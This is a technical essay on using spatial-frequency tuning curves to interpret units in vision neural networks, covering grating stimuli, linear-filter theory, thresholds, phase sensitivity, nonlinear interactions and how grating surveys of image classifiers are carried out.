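# Spatial-frequency tuning curves as interpretability probes for vision networks

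## Gratings, tuning curves and the claims they are used to support

A spatial-frequency tuning curve shows how strongly one element of a visual system responds to striped patterns of varying fineness. Neuroscientists have plotted such curves for cells in the eye and brain since the 1960s. Researchers now also plot them for elements of artificial neural networks that process images, as part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The measurement is simple, but people use the curves to support claims of very different strength, from a description of how an element responds to an account of what it does for the network.

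Many of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map with one response per position. That map is a channel, and researchers usually treat a channel as the counterpart of a neuron. For instance, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) uses "artificial neuron" to mean a convolutional filter. In other networks the counterpart is one coordinate of a layer's output. The word "unit" covers both. Because a channel has a response at every position, an experimenter who wants one number per image has to pick a position or pool over the map.

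### The stimulus

A grating is a striped image whose brightness varies as a sine wave. *TAVAE* (2026), a paper on context effects in the visual cortex, gives the formula in one line:

g(X, Y) = C · sin(2πf · (X cos θ + Y sin θ) + φ)

Here X and Y give the position in the image, θ is the orientation, φ is the phase, C is the contrast and f is the spatial frequency. Changing the phase slides the stripes sideways, and a shift of π swaps the light and dark stripes.

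The usual measure of contrast is Michelson's, which Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, adopted for their work on human vision:

contrast = (maximum luminance − minimum luminance) / (2 × mean luminance)

On a screen with a mean luminance of 500 candelas per square metre, a grating of contrast 0.5 ranges from 250 to 750. Network studies often use the contrast C only as a scaling factor on pixel values. The sine in the *TAVAE* formula averages to zero, so Michelson's ratio is undefined for it without an added grey background.

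Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, and a figure means little unless the distance comes with it. The *TAVAE* gratings have f = 3 on coordinates that run from −1 to 1. That puts six cycles across the image, or about 0.15 cycles per pixel on a grid 40 pixels wide. Vision scientists count cycles per degree of visual angle instead, because the size of a pattern on the retina depends on how far away it is. A network has no retina and no viewing distance, so anyone who compares it with an animal must assume a field of view. Kong and colleagues assumed that an image spans 6.4 degrees, as an earlier study of the same monkey recordings had done. A grating with 56 cycles across the image then has a frequency of

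56 cycles / 6.4 degrees = 8.75 cycles per degree.

If they had assumed 10 degrees, the same pixels would have converted to 5.6 cycles per degree, and the network's units would have looked closer to or further from the monkey's cells even though the network had not changed.

Researchers commonly plot frequency on a logarithmic scale and measure distances along it in octaves. An octave is a doubling, so two frequencies f₁ and f₂ are log₂(f₂/f₁) octaves apart. The highest frequency a digital image can represent is half a cycle per pixel, called the Nyquist limit. Stripes finer than that appear in the image as false, coarser stripes, an effect known as aliasing. An image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, so a 56-cycle grating is one octave below the limit.

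A full-field grating covers the whole image. A Gabor patch is a grating that fades out under a Gaussian window, so it covers only part of the image. A patch with only a few cycles contains a small spread of frequencies rather than a single one. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision transformers (networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together), uses gratings under a Gaussian envelope at 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies, for 720 combinations. Its highest frequency stays below the Nyquist limit for the model's image patches. Kong and colleagues used 1,000 Gabor patches, combining ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases.

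### Reading a curve

A unit's response to such images depends on orientation, phase, contrast and frequency together, and there is more than one way to reduce this to a one-dimensional tuning curve. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, found each cell's best orientation and held it fixed while they varied the frequency. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines networks trained to reproduce the activity of mouse visual cortex, averages over the properties not on the plot. The two methods can give different curves for the same unit. A unit that prefers fine vertical stripes and coarse horizontal ones would show a single peak if orientation were fixed, and perhaps two after averaging. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, avoided the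 problem by averaging over phase alone and keeping orientation and frequency as a joint, two-dimensional profile.

A unit's preferred spatial frequency is the frequency at which its tuning curve peaks. Some studies take the highest measured point, while *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* fits a smooth seven-parameter function and takes its maximum. Either way, the result depends on the range of frequencies tested. If the curve is still rising at the finest grating, the reported preferred frequency is only the highest one tested.

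Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which the curve stays above half its peak. De Valois and colleagues give the example of a cell with a maximum response of 50 at 7 cycles per degree. If the response falls to 25 at 5 and at 10 cycles per degree, the bandwidth is one octave. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a one-octave band centred on 0.5 cycles per degree is less than 1 cycle per degree wide, while one centred on 16 is about 10 wide. Bandwidth describes only the part of the curve near the peak. Xing, Ringach and colleagues (2004), in *Correlation of local and global orientation and spatial frequency tuning*, contrast it with measures that include responses to a broader range of stimuli and can therefore reflect a weak response far from the peak.

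The curve's overall shape is also informative. A band-pass curve falls away on both sides of its peak. A low-pass curve falls steeply at high frequencies but only gently, or not at all, at low ones, so it may have no lower half-height point from which to measure a bandwidth. In the macaque, most cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, are low-pass, whereas most cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) are band-pass.

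A contrast sensitivity function (CSF) looks much like a tuning curve and has the same horizontal axis, but it describes a whole observer. At each frequency, the experimenter finds the lowest contrast at which the observer can detect a grating, and sensitivity is one divided by that contrast. The experimenter thus holds the response fixed, at "barely visible", and measures the contrast needed to produce it, whereas the most familiar kind of tuning curve is measured at a fixed contrast. Campbell and Robson found that human sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree with a field two degrees across. Researchers can also measure a network's CSF if they add a readout, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen activations to report whether a grating is present. The two terms overlap in the older literature. De Valois and colleagues, for example, measured contrast sensitivity in single cells,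 using a fixed amount of firing in place of detection, and called the result a tuning curve.

### Origins in the study of human and monkey vision

The argument for describing vision in terms of spatial frequency began with human observers. Fourier analysis treats a pattern as a sum of sine waves. A square-wave grating, which has hard-edged bars, is the sum of a sine wave at the grating's own frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker waves at odd multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. The fundamental is 4/π, or about 1.273, times as strong as a sine-wave grating of the same contrast. If only the fundamental affects whether people can detect a faint grating, they should be 1.273 times as sensitive to square-wave gratings as to sine-wave ones. Campbell and Robson, who served as their own subjects, adjusted the contrast of each grating until they could barely see it. For one of them,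 the ratio of the two sensitivities at frequencies above about 1 cycle per degree was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025.

They then raised the contrast until the two kinds of grating began to look different. This happened when the third harmonic reached its own detection threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, that took about 40 times the contrast needed to detect the grating. A model with a single broad filter followed by a peak detector could not account for the results because it gave the harmonics too much influence. Campbell and Robson proposed that the visual system has a set of roughly independent channels, each with its own narrow range of frequencies and its own CSF. The observer's overall CSF would be the envelope of the channels' curves. These are not the channels of a convolutional layer, but the analogy helps explain why the method later looked attractive for networks. The experiments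 did not settle how wide the channels were or what they consisted of in the nervous system.

De Valois and colleagues looked for spatial-frequency channels in single cells. They drifted gratings of several frequencies and contrasts across the receptive fields of 358 cells in macaque V1. A cell's receptive field is the part of the scene to which it responds. Cells covering the same small region near the centre of gaze had peak frequencies from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree. Bandwidths ran from 0.6 to over 2.5 octaves, with medians of 1.4 for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells. (A simple cell fires or falls silent depending on the phase of the grating, while a complex cell responds much the same wherever the bars lie.) The wide spread of peaks supported the idea of many channels, and the spread of bandwidths cast doubt on the idea that the visual system has a single bandwidth. Sensitivity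 hardly varied with preferred frequency. The researchers inferred that the shape of the whole animal's contrast sensitivity function (CSF) probably reflects how many cells prefer each frequency, so a CSF alone is a poor guide to any one cell.

### Why the method moved to networks

Recording from an animal is slow and noisy. De Valois and colleagues needed at least an hour per cell for the main tests and several hours for the full set, and they could not always keep recording from a cell for that long. They also had to average over repeated presentations, because a cell does not respond identically each time. Kong and colleagues used macaque data from only 166 neurons. Median agreement between repeated trials was 0.428 even after a standard statistical correction, and they had to allow for this noise when they scored how well a network predicted the neurons' responses.

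A trained network normally gives the same response to the same image every time, and software can record every unit. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, adopted the grating method from electrophysiology largely because the responses are readily available and a computer can carry out each step for the whole population. They trained 2,490 networks across nine experimental settings, a scale that would be impractical with electrodes. The *IRIS* paper adds that gratings allow precise control over a few interpretable properties, with less variation from image content than photographs have.

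The absence of noise removes one source of error but doesn't make tuning curves easier to interpret. Harris and colleagues warn that units in deeper layers are likely to respond highly nonlinearly, and that their findings there may not carry over to a broader understanding of such cells. They also point to units that output zero for every grating, which is possible in many networks because the activation function sets negative values to zero. Such a unit may respond to nothing at all, or only to a complex pattern that no grating resembles.

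### Faithful explanations and four claims

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. Researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a language system whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they have nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

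The definition also applies to an account of a single unit. Tuning curves seem especially open to the confusion, because neuroscience already has a vocabulary for them. A unit whose curve has one smooth peak looks like a cell in V1, and "fine-texture detector" sounds right to anyone who knows the field, but the resemblance does not test how the unit works. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject all-or-nothing verdicts, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of possible inputs. For a tuning curve, that region starts as the short list of gratings used to measure it.

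Suppose that a unit's curve peaks at 56 cycles per image. Someone might use it to support any of four claims.

1. The unit responds more to gratings of 56 cycles than to coarser or finer ones.
2. The unit's responses to other images follow from its curve, so that it will respond more to a photograph of woven cloth than to one of a clear sky.
3. The unit computes its response by picking out fine stripes through a filter in its incoming weights.
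4. The unit's response to fine detail contributes to the network's output.

The measurement establishes the claim about gratings, within the contrasts, orientations and frequencies tested. The claim about other images is a prediction. A complete set of grating responses guarantees it for a linear filter, but for other units it must be checked. A dispute about V1 shows what such a check can achieve. Schiller and colleagues had found cells with narrow tuning for sine-wave gratings and broad tuning for square-wave ones, and concluded that the cells actually detected bars. De Valois and colleagues replied that the narrow sine-wave tuning predicts the broad square-wave tuning. A cell that responds between 2 and 5 cycles per degree should also respond to a square-wave grating of 1 cycle per degree, because that grating has harmonics at 3 and 5. This is a good prediction from one kind of image to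 another, but it is weaker support for their further claim about how the cortex works, that spatial frequencies are the basic units of visual analysis.

The claim about computation needs evidence from inside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Inferring a mechanism from a tuning curve relies on a similar assumption with much less evidence, since it assumes that units that respond alike to gratings compute their responses in the same way. A unit could have its 56-cycle peak because it applies a single filter, because it combines several earlier units, or because coarse stripes suppress it, and the curve might look the same in each case.

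A unit can also respond strongly to fine stripes even if later layers do not use its output. Testing the unit's contribution requires ablation, which means silencing it or replacing its output and seeing what changes downstream. A network's spatial-frequency reliance is the degree to which its decisions depend on image content in a given frequency band. Counting the units that prefer fine stripes does not measure this reliance. Recovering fine detail from the activations with a readout does not measure it either, because the network may not use all the information its activations contain.

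Networks with the same design can differ in which of these claims hold for them. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied tuning for direction of motion, not spatial frequency, in 50 trained versions of a model of fruit-fly vision, all with the same wiring plan. T4 and T5 neurons are the fly's motion detectors. A step-by-step search for a small set of cell types that would preserve their tuning succeeded in 25 of the 50 models. When Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, the motion behaviour under test survived on at most two of eight video clips in 40 models, and on more than two in the other ten.

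## What a tuning curve determines, in theory

How much a tuning curve determines about a unit depends mainly on whether the unit is linear. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Signals, Linear Systems, and Convolution* (Heeger, 2000) gives two tests for linearity: doubling the strength of an input doubles the response (homogeneity), and the response to the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the responses to each (additivity). Few units in a trained vision network pass both tests, because activation functions are nonlinear. But the linear case has an exact solution, and it makes clear what goes wrong for nonlinear units.

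### The response of a linear filter to a grating

Hold the orientation fixed, so that position is a single number x, and write w(x) for the unit's weight at x. A grating of contrast c, frequency f and phase φ is c · cos(2πfx + φ). (Using a cosine instead of a sine only shifts the phase by a quarter of a cycle.) The unit's response is

r = Σ w(x) · c · cos(2πfx + φ)

The cosine is the real part of e^(iφ) · e^(i2πfx). The phase term is the same at every position, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is one complex number per frequency, the Fourier transform of the filter:

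W(f) = Σ w(x) · e^(i2πfx)

The response is then the real part of c · e^(iφ) · W(f), which is

r = c · |W(f)| · cos(φ + arg W(f))

As the stripes slide across the filter, the response rises and falls as a cosine. Its height is the contrast times |W(f)|, the filter's amplitude at that frequency. The other term, arg W(f), is the filter's phase, and it fixes where the stripes must lie to produce the largest response. (Many textbooks put a minus sign in the exponent, which reverses the sign of the phase.)

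An experimenter who slides each grating and records the largest response gets c|W(f)|, and dividing by the contrast c gives the amplitude |W(f)|. Heeger notes that sinusoids make measurement efficient because each frequency requires only two numbers, a scale (the amplitude) and a shift (the phase). The grating position that produces the largest response would give the phase, but a tuning curve records only the amplitude.

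The loss of phase matters because phase distinguishes line filters from edge filters. For example, on a strip of eight pixels whose ends join, only whole numbers of cycles fit. Adding a one-cycle cosine to a two-cycle cosine gives the line filter below, and adding the two corresponding sines gives the edge filter.

| Position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
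| Line filter | −0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Edge filter | 0.29 | −1 | −1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 1 | −0.29 | 0 |

Both filters have an amplitude of 4 at one and two cycles and zero at every other frequency that fits the strip, so their tuning curves are identical. When the input is a single bright pixel of value 1 at position 0, the line filter responds with 2 and the edge filter with 0. When the input is a step, with −1 at the three negative positions, +1 at positions 1 to 3 and zero elsewhere, the line filter responds with 0 and the edge filter with 4.83.

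Gabor filters, which resemble many first-layer filters in trained networks, behave in nearly the same way. Multiplying a sinusoid by a Gaussian produces a Gaussian spectrum centred on the sinusoid's frequency (Simoncelli, 2001, *Review of Linear System Theory*). Changing the sinusoid from a cosine to a sine turns a line filter into an edge filter but hardly changes the amplitudes, unless the filter contains very few cycles. Simoncelli also shows that moving a pattern sideways changes only its phases, so a tuning curve gives no information about where in the image a unit's filter lies.

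### Why linearity and shift-invariance are both needed

Any image is a sum of gratings, so an experimenter who knows a linear unit's response to each grating, including the phase, can predict its response to any image by scaling and adding those responses. Linearity is enough to predict a unit at one position, but predicting a whole channel from that position also requires shift-invariance, which means that moving the input moves the output by the same amount and changes nothing else.

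Simoncelli points out that linearity and shift-invariance are independent properties. A layer that doubled the brightness of the left half of every image would be linear but not shift-invariant. Its output for a grating would have twice the amplitude on the left as on the right, which no single scale and shift can describe. A layer that squared every pixel would be shift-invariant but not linear. It would turn a grating of frequency f into a constant plus a grating of frequency 2f, and its output for a sum of two gratings would include a product term that neither grating produces alone. For these reasons, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, describe Fourier characterization as complete only for linear, shift-invariant systems.

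A convolutional layer has both properties up to its activation function, except for effects at the image border and the positions skipped when the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. A whole network has neither, but it may come close under restricted conditions. Li and colleagues studied autoencoders, in this case networks trained to restore blurred and noisy images. Near a uniform grey image, the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion approximate the response, so such a network is roughly a linear filter for faint gratings. The approximation weakens as contrast rises, so they tested the networks with gratings of several contrasts and used the changes in the tuning curves to describe the nonlinearity. The same check works for a single unit, because a linear unit's curves at different contrasts are exact multiples of one another.

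### Rectification and thresholds

Many networks follow each filter with rectification, which sets negative values to zero:

R = max(0, c · |W(f)| · cos(φ + arg W(f)))

The response is now positive for half of each cycle. A cosine with its negative half removed has a mean of 1/π over the full cycle, so the response averaged over phase is c|W(f)|/π, or about 0.32 times the peak response. Since the same factor applies at every frequency, the curve has the same shape as the linear filter's.

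Additivity fails, however, because a pattern that drives the filter to −1 produces no response on its own but cancels the response to a pattern that drives it to +1 when the two are combined. In this simple case, an experimenter can recover the size and sign of the filter's output before rectification by measuring the response to a grating and subtracting the response to the same grating with light and dark swapped.

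Units also have a bias, a constant that the network adds before rectification. A grey background contributes another constant, equal to the grey level times the sum of the weights. If the total of these two constants is negative, it acts as a threshold that the grating must exceed. If it is positive and large, the response never reaches zero and rectification has no effect. Averaging over phase would then give the same constant at every frequency, so the unit would appear to have no tuning.

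A threshold changes the curve's shape, and the change depends on contrast. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the filter's amplitude is 1.0 at its preferred frequency and 0.5 at a second frequency. At contrast 1, the peak responses are 0.6 and 0.1. At contrast 0.5, they are 0.1 and 0, so the curve no longer shows any response at the second frequency. Without the threshold, the response at the second frequency would be half the maximum at both contrasts.

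The effect on bandwidth is large. With a peak amplitude of 1 and a threshold of 0.4, the curve falls to half its height where

|W(f)| = (1 + 0.4/c) / 2

Suppose a filter's amplitude falls off as 2^(−d²), where d is the distance from the preferred frequency in octaves. The filter's own bandwidth is two octaves. The measured response falls to half its peak where the filter's amplitude is 0.7 at contrast 1 and 0.9 at contrast 0.5. With the same weights, a grating experiment would therefore give a bandwidth of 1.43 octaves at contrast 1 and 0.78 at contrast 0.5.

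Vision scientists call this narrowing the iceberg effect, because only the part of the tuning above the threshold is visible. In *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex*, Carandini and Ferster (2000) measured the voltage inside cells and the firing of the same cells. The average half-width of the orientation tuning was 38 degrees for voltage and 23 degrees for firing.

A fixed threshold also predicts that tuning broadens as contrast rises, but orientation tuning barely does. In *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex*, Priebe and Ferster (2008) explain this discrepancy largely by noise. The voltage varies from trial to trial, so a cell sometimes fires even when its average voltage is below threshold. Averaging over trials turns the sharp corner at the threshold into a smooth power law with an exponent usually between 2.5 and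 5. Raising c|W(f)| to a power narrows the curve by the same amount at every contrast. With an exponent of 3, the two-octave filter above would always measure 1.15 octaves. Constant bandwidth therefore doesn't prove that a unit is linear. Units in a trained network have no such noise to smooth their thresholds, so a unit with a single filter is more likely to show the contrast dependence in the worked example.

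Spatial-frequency tuning in the macaque is closer to the simple threshold's prediction. *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1* cites earlier macaque work in which the preferred frequency did not change as contrast rose, while both half-height points moved outward. In *Spatial frequency selectivity in macaque LGN and V1*, however, Levy (2023) recorded from both the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and V1, and found that tuning shifted with contrast in both places, and by more in V1. For one complex cell in V1, the curves of response against contrast at different frequencies crossed, so which of two gratings drives such a cell harder depends on their contrast.

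### Phase sensitivity and what averaging hides

Neuroscientists usually summarize a cell's sensitivity to phase with the ratio F1/F0, measured while a grating drifts across the receptive field. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* defines F1 as the part of the response that oscillates at the drift frequency, and F0 as the mean response minus the cell's spontaneous activity. A ratio above 1 marks a simple cell and a ratio below 1 a complex cell. For models that take still images, a series of gratings at different phases can replace the drifting one.

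The rectified linear filter has an F1/F0 of π/2, or about 1.57, because its mean is c|W(f)|/π and its oscillation at the drift frequency has an amplitude of c|W(f)|/2. An energy unit is at the other extreme, with an F1 of zero. It squares the outputs of a line filter and an edge filter with matching amplitudes and adds them. One output varies as the cosine of the phase and the other as the sine, and since cos² + sin² = 1, the sum is c²|W(f)|² at every phase. A purely linear unit, with no rectification, has a mean of zero, so its ratio is undefined and its phase-averaged tuning curve is flat.

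Averaging over phase can give different units the same curve. A rectified filter with a peak response of 1 averages about 0.32, the same as a unit that responds with 0.32 at every phase. The average also does not show whether a unit prefers a bright line on a dark background or the reverse. Averaging a channel's map over positions has much the same effect as averaging over phase, because a full-field grating presents a different phase at each position. Taking the map's maximum instead approximates the peak response. If the average includes only a few phases, the curve may also have errors that depend on how those phases line up with the filter. With four phases, the estimate for the rectified filter ranges from 0.25 to 0.35.

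F1/F0 can also mislead, because a unit with a low ratio may still be sensitive to phase. *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* describes a small artificial network in which one unit had a ratio of 0.02, which would classify it as a complex cell. That unit received connections of the same sign from units whose filters were inverted copies of each other. In the simplest version of that circuit, two rectified units with opposite filters feed a third, and their sum is c|W(f)| · |cos(φ + arg W(f))|. This sum repeats twice per cycle, so F1 is exactly zero, but the response still falls to zero at two phases. A low ratio therefore shows only that swapping light and dark has little effect.

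Thresholds also change the F1/F0 ratio. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.4 and an amplitude of 1, the ratio is about 1.75 at contrast 1 and 1.92 at contrast 0.5. The change can be larger in the cortex. According to *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, studies in cats and monkeys found some V1 neurons that were insensitive to phase at high contrast but sensitive to it at low contrast. Priebe, Mechler and colleagues (2004), in *The contribution of spike threshold to the dichotomy*, argue that the threshold turns a continuous range of inputs into what look like two separate classes of cell. The ratio describes a unit's output under particular conditions, and the wiring behind it may divide much less clearly into two classes.

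### Three computations with the same curve

An experimenter could help with several of these problems by sampling more gratings, varying phase and contrast, and keeping every response instead of averaging. For some nonlinear units, though, no set of single gratings is large enough.

Let E(f₁) and E(f₂) be the energy an image contains in two bands of spatial frequency that do not overlap. Scale the energy so that a grating of contrast c within a band has an energy of c², whatever its phase. Consider a unit with the response

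R = E(f₁) + k · E(f₁) · E(f₂)

A single grating falls in at most one of the two bands, so at least one of the two energies is zero, which makes their product zero. The unit's response is therefore E(f₁) for every value of k. Measuring it at all frequencies, orientations, phases and contrasts would give the same results whatever the value of k, with a peak in the first band and no response in the second.

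An image that contains both bands separates the units. With a contrast of 0.8 in each, both energies are 0.64, and the response is 0.64 + k · 0.41:

| Value of k | Any grating in the first band | Any grating in the second band | Both at contrast 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | c² | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0 | c² | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | c² | 0 | 1.05 |

Adding two gratings of contrast 0.8 could require a screen to go darker than black, although a network's input has no such limit in principle. At contrasts of 0.5, which a screen can display, the responses are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.31.

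If the first band is the finer one, all three units look like detectors of fine stripes. That description is accurate when k = 0. When k = −1, the unit responds to fine stripes mainly where coarse structure is absent, and when k = 1, it responds most where the two occur together. Photographs usually combine a wide range of frequencies, so the part of the computation that single gratings don't reveal would be active for many of the network's inputs. Some units in image networks do respond to a combination of two bands. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond where fine detail on one side of a boundary meets coarse detail on the other.

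An ordinary rectified unit can behave in much the same way without multiplying anything. Suppose that it receives a positive weight from an earlier unit tuned to fine stripes and a negative weight from one tuned to coarse stripes:

R = max(0, A(fine) − A(coarse))

Coarse stripes alone make the total negative, which rectification sets to zero, so the tuning curve is identical to that of a unit with no negative weight. When both inputs are at 0.8, however, the unit with the negative weight outputs 0 and the other outputs 0.8.

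Cells in V1 show the same pattern. In recordings from two monkeys, *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* presented two overlapping gratings, one at a site's preferred orientation and one at right angles to it, each at five contrasts. At an example site, the second grating alone produced a negligible response at any contrast, but it reduced the response to the preferred grating. An orientation tuning curve would have shown only the negligible response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that activate macaque V1 neurons least are specific combinations of orientation, spatial frequency, phase and size, and that these differ systematically from what excites the same neurons.

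### What mixtures of gratings add

A single mixture is enough to find k in the two-band example. Subtracting the responses to the two gratings shown separately from the response to both together leaves k · E(f₁) · E(f₂), or 0.41k at the contrasts above. For a linear unit, this difference is always zero.

Levy carried out a version of this test on single neurons in anaesthetized macaques. The mixtures contained three, five or seven gratings of neighbouring frequencies, and each component also appeared alone. A shortfall from the sum of the separate responses was to be expected, because most neurons saturate as their input grows. Levy therefore fitted a saturation curve to each neuron:

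mixture response = R₀ · p / (p + p₅₀)

Here p is the sum of the responses to the separate components, R₀ is the maximum response, and p₅₀ is the value of p that gives half of R₀. If a neuron's responses to mixtures depended only on p, they would stay near this curve whatever frequencies the mixtures contained. Departures from the curve varied with frequency about twice as much in V1 as in the LGN, with medians of 0.0071 and 0.0035 on Levy's measure. In neurons that showed this variation, responses to low-frequency mixtures usually fell furthest below the curve. The comparison used 33 V1 neurons and 12 LGN neurons, after more than half of the complex cells were excluded because the saturation curve described them poorly.

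Levy looked for the source of the suppression more directly in a second experiment, which showed 47 V1 neurons a base grating near their preferred frequency with a mask grating on top. The masks varied across seven frequencies and seven contrasts. Twenty-one neurons met a fairly strict criterion for suppression. In the 14 simple cells among them, suppression was strongest for masks at or below the preferred frequency, and on average it became prominent only at mask contrasts of 0.32 and above.

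Complex cells were harder to interpret because a mask within a cell's preferred range both excites and suppresses it. In simple cells, Levy could separate the responses to the mask and the base by drifting the two gratings at different speeds. In complex cells, Levy could measure suppression only when the total response fell below the response to the base alone. One neuron near the border between the two classes could be analyzed both ways. Its mean response showed suppression only from masks at or above the upper end of its tuning, but the oscillating part of its response also showed suppression at most low frequencies. Anyone who applies masks to a phase-insensitive network unit will have the same difficulty.

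The leading model of this suppression is divisive normalization, in which the activity of a pool of neighbouring neurons divides a neuron's response. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* notes that researchers first proposed it to explain how V1 neurons adjust their sensitivity and later found it in areas as different as those for smell and decision-making. A simplified version for two bands is

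R = E(f₁) / (s + E(f₁) + v · E(f₂))

where s is a constant and v is the weight of the second band in the pool. For a single grating in the first band, v has no effect, and a grating in the second band alone gives zero. Single gratings therefore cannot reveal v, just as they could not reveal k. With s = 0.36, a grating of contrast 0.8 in the first band gives 0.64. Adding a second grating of the same contrast leaves the response at 0.64 if v is 0 and lowers it to 0.39 if v is 1.

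In the standard normalization model, the pool includes neurons with a wide range of preferences. Levy found that a version whose pool weights depended on spatial frequency better accounted for the responses of most neurons. The weights were typically largest at frequencies below the neuron's own preferred frequency. Conventional convolutional units have fixed nonlinearities and don't divide by their neighbours' activity, but negative weights from units that prefer coarse stripes could produce a similar result.

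When adding a second grating weakens a neuron's response to the first, the cause need not be inhibition between cortical neurons, though that had seemed the obvious explanation. Priebe and Ferster built a model of a cat's simple cell without such inhibition. Its inputs from the LGN saturated at high contrast and could not fall below zero. Adding a grating at right angles to the preferred one reduced the model's input by about 15 per cent when the preferred grating had high contrast and by about 50 per cent when it had low contrast. In real cells, the voltage response fell by 9 and 52 per cent. Their firing rates fell by more, 29 and 89 per cent, which the model could reproduce with an added threshold.

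Thresholds can also have the opposite effect, making the response to two gratings together larger than the sum of the responses to each alone. If two gratings each drive a filter to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4, neither produces a response alone, but together they can produce 0.2. Levy saw this effect in some neurons when the responses were weak and thought a threshold was the likely cause, but could not distinguish it from a true dependence on frequency.

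The number of possible mixtures grows quickly. Ten frequencies at ten orientations make 100 gratings, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, before any variation in phase or contrast. Even testing every pair would not be conclusive, because a unit could contain a product of three energies that is zero for every pair. An experimenter can use mixtures to rule out particular explanations and measure particular interactions, but has to decide which ones to look for.

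### Which of the four claims follow

If the unit whose curve peaks at 56 cycles per image is linear, then at every contrast it responds more to gratings of that frequency than to coarser or finer ones, because changing the contrast only scales the whole curve by the same factor.

The claim about other images follows exactly if the experimenter has both amplitude and phase for every frequency and orientation. Amplitudes alone still predict the sum of squared responses over a linear, shift-invariant channel's map, which by Parseval's theorem depends only on the amplitudes of the filter and the image. For example, the line filter and the edge filter each produce squared responses that sum to 8 on the strip with the single bright pixel. Amplitudes measured at all orientations therefore predict whether woven cloth drives the channel harder overall than a clear sky, but not where in the cloth the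 channel will respond.

Amplitude and phase together also give the linear unit's filter, through the inverse Fourier transform. If the unit takes its input directly from the pixels, the filter is its set of incoming weights, which a researcher could read directly from the network without using gratings. If several linear layers lie in between, the filter combines them all, and many different sets of weights could have produced it. Even in the linear case, amplitude and phase do not show that the unit contributes to the network's output.

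For nonlinear units in general, a tuning curve determines only the responses to gratings at the tested contrasts and phases. In the two-band example, units with the same curve respond differently to mixtures, and for different reasons, so the curve doesn't determine their responses to other images or the computation they perform. The exception is a single linear filter followed by rectification. Its grating responses, including phase, still determine the filter, and its response to any image is the linear prediction with negative values set to zero. First-layer units in many convolutional networks are of this kind, once the experimenter accounts for the bias. Deeper units combine the rectified outputs of earlier ones, and responses to single gratings cannot establish that such a unit behaves like one simple filter.

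## Grating surveys of image-classification networks

A grating survey measures a tuning curve for every unit in a layer and reports the distribution of preferred frequencies. There are two main surveys of networks trained to classify photographs. Kong and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, compared networks trained on sharp photographs with networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. In both surveys, units in the ordinary networks tended to prefer finer gratings than units in the comparison networks. Because the two teams measured their curves differently, the direction of this result is more reliable than any particular frequency.

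### From gratings to a tuning curve

Experimenters first draw gratings at the network's input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 Gabor patches at ten frequencies from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image, spaced about half an octave apart. Each patch had a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 35 pixels. Jang and Tong used 1,500 gratings that filled the image, combining 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image with 15 orientations and four phases.

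The gratings then need the same preprocessing as the training photographs. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the usual preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Skipping this step would reduce a grating's contrast to less than a quarter of the intended value. After preprocessing, a mid-grey pixel becomes about 0.07 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.42 in blue, so a grey background still gives the network a nonzero input.

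Next, the experimenter runs every grating through the network and saves the output of the chosen layer. Kong and colleagues kept only the response at the centre of each channel's map, because every position in a channel applies the same filter. Jang and Tong averaged over the whole map. Both teams then averaged the responses at each frequency over all orientations and phases, and took the frequency with the highest average as the unit's preferred frequency. Kong and colleagues discarded units whose tuning curves were completely flat.

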